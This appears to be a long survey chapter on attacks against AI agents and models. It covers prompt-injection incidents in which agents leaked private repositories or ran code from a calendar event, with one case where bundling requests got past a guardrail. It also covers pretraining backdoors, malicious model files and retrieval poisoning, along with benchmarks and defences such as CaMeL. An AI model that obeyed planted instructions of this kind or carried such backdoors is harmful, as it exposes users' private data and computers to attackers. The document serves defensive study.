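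The company that makes the agent could limit each session to one repository. Invariant Labs published a rule that does this by blocking any call whose repository or owner differs from that of an earlier call. In the demonstration, the agent had already opened the Pacman repository, so the rule would have stopped its first attempt to open a private one. The rule would also stop a programmer from using one session to update a shared library and a program in another repository that uses it. Invariant Labs, which sells the product that enforces the rule, says the agent keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but this is true only of work that stays in one repository.

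As another safeguard, Claude Desktop already asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. The researchers observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass points out that confirmation protects only people who check every detail, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls. An application could reduce the number of prompts by asking only before the agent publishes something, but the user would still have to read the whole pull request to notice a salary in it.

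A model developer can train the model to be more suspicious of GitHub issues. Invariant Labs doubts that this is enough, because developers cannot anticipate during training what each organisation considers private or permissible. A more suspicious model might also refuse reasonable requests from outside contributors. A year later, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

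Invariant Labs also wrote that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a server patch, but GitHub's later changes show that a connector's author can do a lot to reduce the risk. In August GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets. The scan looks for tokens, keys and credentials, so it would not have caught the salary or the moving plans. In December GitHub (2025) added an optional "lockdown mode" and began sanitising content by default. Lockdown mode shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the repository directly), so it would have hidden the Pacman issue.

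When a developer proposed such a filter earlier in 2025, DevClass called it "crude" because it would also remove many useful contributions. GitHub's later settings are finer-grained. In Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents automatically, GitHub replaced the lockdown switch with a minimum level of trust (*Weekly Update*, 2026). GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests that an agent reviewing code should see only trusted code. An agent that sorts strangers' bug reports has to read untrusted text, so either its access to private data or its ability to send data out must be limited instead.

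Willison puts most of the burden on users. He observes that vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they cannot protect people who combine tools themselves. This is a fair warning, but users would have to notice a danger that isn't in any single tool's description.

### The calendar that could run code

In February 2026 the security company LayerX and Anthropic disagreed over a combination of tools in Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop's extensions are MCP servers that a user installs with one click, and they run with the user's full privileges on the computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who has connected both Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs. The user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events and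 "take care of it". One event, named "Task Management", contains instructions to download code from a repository and run it. Claude does so, and whoever wrote the event can now take over the computer.

LayerX rated this flaw 10 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. It argued that calendar text should never pass to a program that runs code unless the user has agreed at least once, and that Claude Desktop lacked a boundary between the two. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic says the case "falls outside our current threat model" because the user must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. It recommends the same caution as with any third-party software.

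The two sides disagree about what the user agreed to. LayerX reported that no confirmation appeared, which is consistent with Anthropic's reply if the user had switched confirmations off. But someone who approves a calendar reader and later a program runner has not obviously agreed to let text from the first control the second. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions, which can form 1,225 pairs, and no user will think through each one. Anthropic could require a fresh confirmation before code runs whenever Claude has read outside text. That would interrupt people who chose uninterrupted automation, but it would address the risk of combining extensions. Roy Paz of LayerX called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who secures which layer.

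### GitLost

In July 2026, a public issue again led to a leak from a private repository, this time through GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* reports that the security company Noma planted a request in an issue written to look like a note from a sales executive. The note asked for the colour of a login page, the README of a public repository and, "Additionally", the README of a private one. The agent posted both files in a public comment. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the guardrails had blocked the request for the private file when it was made on its own.

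mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the published configuration and found the same GitHub MCP server as in the 2025 demonstration, now with a read-only token. The restriction did not help, because a separate job posted the agent's answer. That job could only add a comment, but nothing checked whether the comment contained another repository's files.

Noma called this a critical vulnerability. GitHub did not respond to questions from the technology site The Register, and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for its documentation, as The Next Web's *GitLost* reported. Other developers defended GitHub in comments under Noma's test issue. They pointed out that the workflow's own permissions covered only its own repository, so the researchers must have created a broader token by hand, against GitHub's advice to grant access to as few repositories as possible. In their view, Noma had found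 a careless configuration, not a vulnerability. mcp.directory accepts the facts but answers that any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that the important question is how many organisations have similar tokens.

Nobody has published that number, but *GitInject* (2026) gives some idea of how common agents have become in automated GitHub jobs. It found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action in September, and 1,600 that referred to Google's equivalent. The counts do not show which of these jobs hold broad tokens.

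The developers are right that GitHub cannot stop a customer from issuing a broad token, but GitHub does choose the default for the filter that limits an agent to certain repositories. By default, the filter allows every repository the token can access, so a customer who issues too broad a token has no second limit unless they set one. A narrower default would have blocked this leak, though it would require extra configuration from some customers.

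GitLost had no CVE number when mcp.directory wrote about it, but an ordinary coding error in lockdown mode received one in June 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) explains that when several people shared a server, the server used the first user's credentials for everyone's lockdown checks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) traces the error to one function in versions 0.22.0 through 1.1.1. The GitLost leak cannot be traced to a function or range of versions in this way.

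*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026, including on its free plan. Agents start with read-only access, and separate jobs make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that these protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows given direct write permission, so each customer's safety still depends on their configuration.

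## Poisoned training data, malicious model files and poisoned document stores

In the Copilot and GitHub cases, the attackers sent text to a working application without changing the model. An attacker can also act long before anyone uses the application, by planting examples in a model's training data, hiding a program in the file that holds the weights, or adding false documents to a store that the application searches.

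Security guidance often groups these attacks under "poisoning" or "attacks on the model". OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks has a single entry for data and model poisoning. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) defines model-level attacks as those that compromise the model itself, but it includes an attack on a document store alongside an experiment on training data. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) mentions "poisoning, supply-chain tampering" together as threats to the integrity of models and data, but its list of defences puts document stores under data security and model scanning under supply-chain security. The distinction matters because a company that mistakes a false document for a flaw in the model may replace a sound model and keep the document.

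### The 250-document experiment

A developer first trains a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to answer questions, refuse some requests and use tools. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence pretraining. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, because a model that misbehaved all the time would fail its developer's tests.

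In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that, at least for a simple backdoor, an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would require an impractical number of documents for larger models because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They trained each model size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three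 times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. This behavior is harmless in a laboratory, and they could measure it without any post-training. They compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

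The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

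The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This last behaviour is harmful, but an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into a company's fine-tuning data, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

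The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, before post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds in larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

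### Backdoors that survive post-training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), another team including Anthropic researchers, tested a harmful backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

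In one version, the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer. The team gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the malicious command. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. The rates for a single try would be lower. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

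The file-path version changes r, the first factor in the formula p = r × f × e. An attacker normally has to get hostile text into the context, but here the victim's own request supplies the trigger, so filtering incoming documents would not help.

This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. At 0.1% of the training data, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in the earlier study. They also tried 2,500 short documents, which together contained roughly as much text as those 250. With these, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents, so nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages are enough to take over an agent.

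It is also uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend. They used planted text to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This may be because the bias had no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning examples may weaken a general preference, but they can do little to correct a response to a trigger they seldom or never contain. Both teams also worked with models far smaller than today's leading ones.

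### How planted text reaches a training set

Publishing 250 documents does not guarantee that they will enter a model's training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in website comments would do so. In a sample of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers simulated posting on those pages, 71.9% of the comments remained after software extracted the text. Only 5.5% of those then passed one developer's published filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13%.

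At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need to try only about 6,000. But the test comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text.

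Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The backdoor in the 250-document study may therefore be among the easiest to remove before training. Anthropic argues that access to the data developers use was already the main limit on attackers, and the low survival rate supports this.

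Website owners and model developers can both act at this stage. Graf and colleagues suggest that owners require users to log in before commenting, limit how often they can post, and use moderation tools. Developers could separate comments from the main text of a page and flag comments that appear between two visits by the crawler, the program that collects the pages. Hu and colleagues are less hopeful about filtering, because their most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose and had no unusual format that a filter could search for.

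### Finding and removing a backdoor

A backdoor in a model's weights is present in every application that uses the model, even if unrelated companies built those applications. An application developer has no faulty line of code to correct, and people disagree about whether a backdoored model should get a CVE number. Developers who use a model over the internet cannot change its weights. Those who have downloaded the weights can train them further, but Matsuoka concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. A more specialised method has removed backdoors more effectively in tests, even when the trigger was unknown.

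Application developers can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox with few privileges and checking risky commands before they run. These measures reduce e in the formula. They would do little to protect a chatbot's users if its backdoor produces gibberish or a false answer.

Anyone with a model's weights can also look for a backdoor before deployment. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the model having memorized poisoned training examples. When prompted with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, a backdoored model tends to reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments and tests which of them dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It works best when the trigger always produces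 the same response.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it.

Other researchers have tested whether a model's output reveals its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. One of the model's 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger based on a theme is harder to find than a fixed phrase, although the test covered free sampling and not Microsoft's complete scanner.

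*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, covering about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which harmful behaviour to look for. A search through about 24,000 candidate tokens found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates. Three methods that had to construct their own candidates never found it, and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A real defender would not have a list that is sure to contain the trigger, especially if the trigger is a long phrase or a style of writing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

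Two studies from November 2026 tested ways to detect backdoors in models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. However, the two models tested were small, and Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows that an attacker can add a backdoor by editing finished weights, without poisoning any training data. Its scanner labelled four of five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it can help an investigator decide where to look first but cannot clear a model for use.

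### Model files that run code

A computer has to load a model's weights from a file, and an attacker can exploit this step without changing how the model behaves. Many files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, use Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects as well as the weights. Those instructions can call functions, so a malicious file can run the attacker's code as soon as someone loads it.

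Microsoft treats malicious model files as malware and distinguishes them from what it calls model poisoning. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Others were still turning up a year later.

PyTorch's "weights_only" setting was meant to protect users by restricting loading to simple kinds of data, such as lists and arrays of numbers, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. PyTorch's documentation described loading with this setting as safe, so careful users relied on it. Ji'an Zhou then found that a file could run commands even with the setting on, according to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*.

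The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity, a measure of how bad an attack could be, at 9.3 out of 10. Docker Scout lists an EPSS score of only about 0.2%, which is an estimate of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

The error was in PyTorch's loading code. A malicious file could contain exact copies of a good model's weights, in which case no test of the model's answers would reveal the attack. Installing a new version of PyTorch fixed the error without any retraining, but it would not remove a backdoor in the weights. People who use a model through a company's website never load the file themselves, so the direct risk falls on the company.

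Updating the software does not always remove the risk. Keras, another machine-learning library, allows a model file to include small pieces of custom code. Newer versions have a "safe mode" that addresses this, but Smith and Ingram warn that Keras may still use the old, vulnerable method for a file made with an older version. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing numbers without instructions, though those numbers can still contain a backdoor.

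Smith and Ingram advise users to check a file's digital signature or checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest or that the training data was clean. They also recommend testing models in an isolated environment, which is especially important when looking for a backdoor, because loading a malicious file to test the model would run the attacker's code.

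### False documents in a store

Retrieval poisoning requires no access to the model's weights or the software that loads them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can only add texts to a store that an application searches, for example by editing Wikipedia. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants five short texts. Each text starts with a copy of the question, so that the search will rank it highly, and continues with an invented passage that supports the false answer. One example is a passage reporting that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

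The researchers tested stores of about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the application gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. They repeated the test with seven other models, including GPT-4, and the success rate never fell below 88%. All eight models are now old, but the similar results suggest that switching from one to another would have offered little protection.

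Both parts of the planted text mattered. When the researchers planted only copies of the question in the smallest store, the search found them every time, but the application gave the false answer to 3% of questions. With only the invented passages, the rate was 69%. The copied question raises r in the formula, and the invented passage raises f.

Unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack uses invented passages that contain no instructions. The model bases its answers on the retrieved documents, as the developer intends, so training it to ignore instructions in those documents would not help. Zou and colleagues also tried planting an explicit instruction to give the false answer. In the smallest store, this worked on 62% of questions, fewer than the invented passages did.

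The experiment favoured the attacker because the application retrieved five texts for each question and the attacker planted five, so the model usually saw little or nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the application retrieves more false texts than texts with the correct answer. The attack would be harder on a subject that many good documents cover. The same paper proposes a different attack, CorruptRAG, whose planted texts can also change the answers to related questions.

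Zou and colleagues tried to remove planted texts by filtering out those with high perplexity, and found this insufficient. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) shows that such a filter can even favour poisoned text. It studied agents that search the web and write reports, and compared 300 snippets of ordinary users' writing with 300 that had poisoned text added. The poisoned snippets were more fluent, so the filter would have discarded honest writing and kept the false text. Asking a model to judge each user-written snippet would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, a small increase that would be worthwhile if the judgments are accurate.

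A false document affects only the applications that search the store containing it, not every application that uses the same model. If an application logs what it retrieves, its operator can trace a wrong answer to the document and delete it. This ends the attack, except for false answers that the application has already saved in its memory or that people have copied elsewhere. The operator can't trace a backdoored model's answer to a training example in this way.

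When the document store is the open web, many applications may retrieve the same false page. An operator can block the page for its own application, but only someone who controls the site can remove it for everyone. A developer may also collect the page and train a future model on it, and deleting the page afterwards will not undo its effect on that model's weights.

An attacker can also combine a backdoor with a retrieved document. Anthropic describes an attacker who puts a trigger on a web page so that a poisoned model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves that page. Deleting the page would stop the gibberish and make the attack look like ordinary retrieval poisoning, but the backdoor would still be in the model's weights, and the same trigger on another page would activate it again.

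| Attack | Where the flaw sits | Who is exposed | Who can detect it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | The weights | Users of every application built on those weights, when the trigger appears | The model's developer, by checking the training data; anyone with the weights, by scanning them, though not reliably | The model's developer, by retraining; people with downloaded weights can try specialised training, and application developers can limit the damage |
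| Malicious model file | Code in the file, and software that runs it during loading | Anyone who loads the file with vulnerable software | The site hosting the file or the person downloading it, with a malware scanner | The maintainers of the loading software, through an update that users install; the hosting site can also remove the file |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents in a store | Users of applications that search the store, when their questions match | The application's operator, from a log of retrieved documents | Whoever controls the store, by deleting the documents; the operator can also block them |

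## Experiments that change the model or the system around it

A model's developer and the company that runs an application built on it can both make indirect prompt injection less likely to succeed, but in different ways. The company that runs an email assistant, for example, usually cannot retrain the model, and the model's developer cannot choose which mailboxes the assistant opens. Researchers estimate how much each can help by running the same application with different models, or the same model in different applications. In the formula p = r × f × e, swapping the model changes f, while redesigning the application mostly changes r and e.

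### Changing the model

A fair comparison must give every model the same tools, documents and attack goals, so that only the model varies. It also needs adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises an instruction that fails instead of replaying a fixed list. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) combines the two in a method developed from a study of 14 models.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) takes a similar approach to business software. It uses imitations of 24 services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira, and gives an agent the same tools as the real services. In each of 215 scenarios, a user makes an ordinary request, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a text that is planted for the agent to find. If the attack fails, Haiku tries again using a judge's comments, with up to five attempts in all.

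The planted texts exploit details the user did not specify, rather than telling the agent to ignore its instructions. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email a summary to the owner of a customer account. A note on the account says that summaries now go to a compliance address, which belongs to the attacker, and the agent sends the summary there.

Without added protection, the attacks succeeded at least partly in 32.1% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 63.7% to 81.4% against seven other models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These rates are higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had already at least partly worked. They therefore rely on the ranking of the models, but the selection affects that too by raising Haiku's rate (79.5%). They attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and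 Sonnet to alignment training, although some of it may come from the selection, and the two models differ in more than their alignment. The selection does not explain why Sonnet's rate was also far below that of Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest rate.

In some scenarios, the user's wording mattered more than the choice of model. When the user told the agent to update only a ticket's description, planted requests to change other fields succeeded no more than 2% of the time with any model.

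*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tests newer models by adding attacks based on the company's own research to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks' success rate ranged from 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% against Grok 4.5. It was 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7.

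Leading models do much worse on other tests. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models on 147 workplace scenarios, and every model failed on most of them. Cohen and Segal's employer, like PromptArmor, has a commercial interest in AI security and benefits from high failure rates. The disagreement between tests also shows how much a failure rate depends on the scenarios, even when the test isolates the model properly.

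*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) compared 31 models using attacks selected from 194,331 written by members of the public. Models that reasoned more before answering were more secure, but larger models were not, so a buyer cannot judge a model's security by its size.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The choice between fixed and adaptive attacks can change the results more than the choice of model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original planted instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise each instruction, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% against the other five.

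The ranking also changed. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the fixed instructions, with a rate of 0.49% compared with 2.05%, but it was more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when the attacker could adapt. A company that chose between them using the fixed test would have picked the model with weaker protection against a persistent attacker.

Part of the increase comes from trying more often. In a smaller experiment on 96 scenarios, Dingeto and Leeney found that repeated attempts added 13.6 percentage points to the success rate, and that learning from each failure added another 8.3, though the sample was too small to rule out that learning had no effect.

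People can also adapt their attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3% of attempts), at least once against every model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded from its early experiments on agent hijacking that tests need to be adaptive.

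### Changing the application: a filter, then CaMeL

The simplest change to an application is a filter. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier to check each tool's response before it reaches the model. They tested it by replaying attacks on three models in scenarios where those models had already failed. The attack success rate fell from 85.7–87.9% to about 11% for all three.

That is larger than the difference between most of the models, but the attacker could not adapt to the filter. The classifier relies on surface signs, such as fake audit-log headings and certain kinds of web address, and an attacker who knew this could leave them out. It caught 99.2% of attacks written by the two models that had supplied its training examples, but only 85.5% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

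CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, one of which never sees untrusted text. It does not try to recognise attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL and describes its main parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of yesterday's meeting notes to a colleague, Bob.

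1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, have them summarised, look up Bob's address, send the email. It has not seen the notes and will not see them later.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, along with a label that records where they came from and who may read them.
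3. A reading model receives the notes and returns a summary. It has no tools. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the model may be fooled, but all it can do is return a bad summary. The interpreter stores the summary in another variable with a label of its own.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's policies. A policy might forbid the program to email text from private notes to anyone who has no right to read them.

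In CaMeL, the planner's program, like a parameterised query, is fixed before the untrusted text arrives, so the planner never has to tell instructions from data. CaMeL does not make either model better at telling the two apart.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows an agent to send mail, an attacker can still use that mail to leak private data. CaMeL's check on labels can allow one email and block another, depending on where the contents came from.

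### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated versions of an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It also has 35 attack goals, such as making the agent send money to the attacker. Researchers can measure how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max. Without protection, the agent completed 66.3% of the tasks when not under attack, and 21.2% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 43.1% of the tasks when not under attack. Under attack, it completed 55.2% of the tasks without CaMeL and 45.2% with it, a smaller difference.

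*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an agent with CaMeL as having "comparable task performance" to an unprotected one, but a drop of 23 points does not fit that description. Li and colleagues were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own defence, which may have affected the size of the drop, but some loss is easy to explain. An ordinary agent can read a tool's result before deciding what to do with it, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the result before anyone has seen it. Weaker models make more mistakes when they do this.

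Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL tends to reduce task completion less as models improve. They used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents share, and first added the format of each tool's results to the tool's description so that the planner would know what to expect. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The average loss for the other three was therefore about 27 points.

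### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, but the planned actions can still go wrong. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, and someone who can alter the bill can redirect the payment without adding any step. A program may also contain a choice, such as replying only if a message is urgent, and the sender can influence which branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a violation.

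Policies can block some of these attacks, but a developer has to write the policies and decide which uses of data are acceptable. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, partly because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose.

The guarantee also assumes that the planner's own inputs, including tool descriptions, are trustworthy. An MCP server's author writes its tool descriptions, so a malicious author can give the planner instructions directly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, attacks through poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 38.1% of the time against unprotected Qwen3-max and 12.3% of the time with CaMeL.

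CaMeL covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An instruction planted in the database told the system to also email the data to an outside address.

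The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the email. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it crossed from one agent to another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents and stops the coordinator from mixing them.

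They then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each rate in the table comes from 949 attacks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

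This experiment varied both the model and the system, so it shows how the two interact. Without CaMeL, the choice of model made a difference of up to 36 points, but with CaMeL in each agent, the difference was half a point. The model's share of the risk therefore depends on the application. A model's weakness matters a great deal in a permissive application and hardly at all in a strict one, at least for the attacks that the strict design covers.

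Two of the low rates in the first column may overstate how well the models resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions either. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, but they came from a fixed benchmark, and adaptive attackers defeated the same model on 65.23% of tasks in *BrowseSafe++*. The two tests also used different applications, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

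### Why a published injection rate does not carry over

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's resistance to prompt injection improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved the problem. It reported that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios had succeeded in Anthropic's own software.

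The card also contains a more general test by Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. PromptArmor measured 10.0% for the same model. All three figures can be correct because they describe Opus 5 with different tools, tasks, attackers and surrounding software. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 does not get Anthropic's browser software with it. Even for that software, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

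An earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much the attack success rate can vary with the same model weights. According to VentureBeat, an attack failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Changing the setting thus made a bigger difference than changing the model did in AgentRedBench.

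Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret when the model and the system around it change together. In a post on prompt injection defences, Anthropic compared the original version of its Chrome extension with a new one that had both a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and new safeguards. Users of the extension can see from this comparison how much safer they are, but other developers can't work out how much of the improvement they would get from the model alone.

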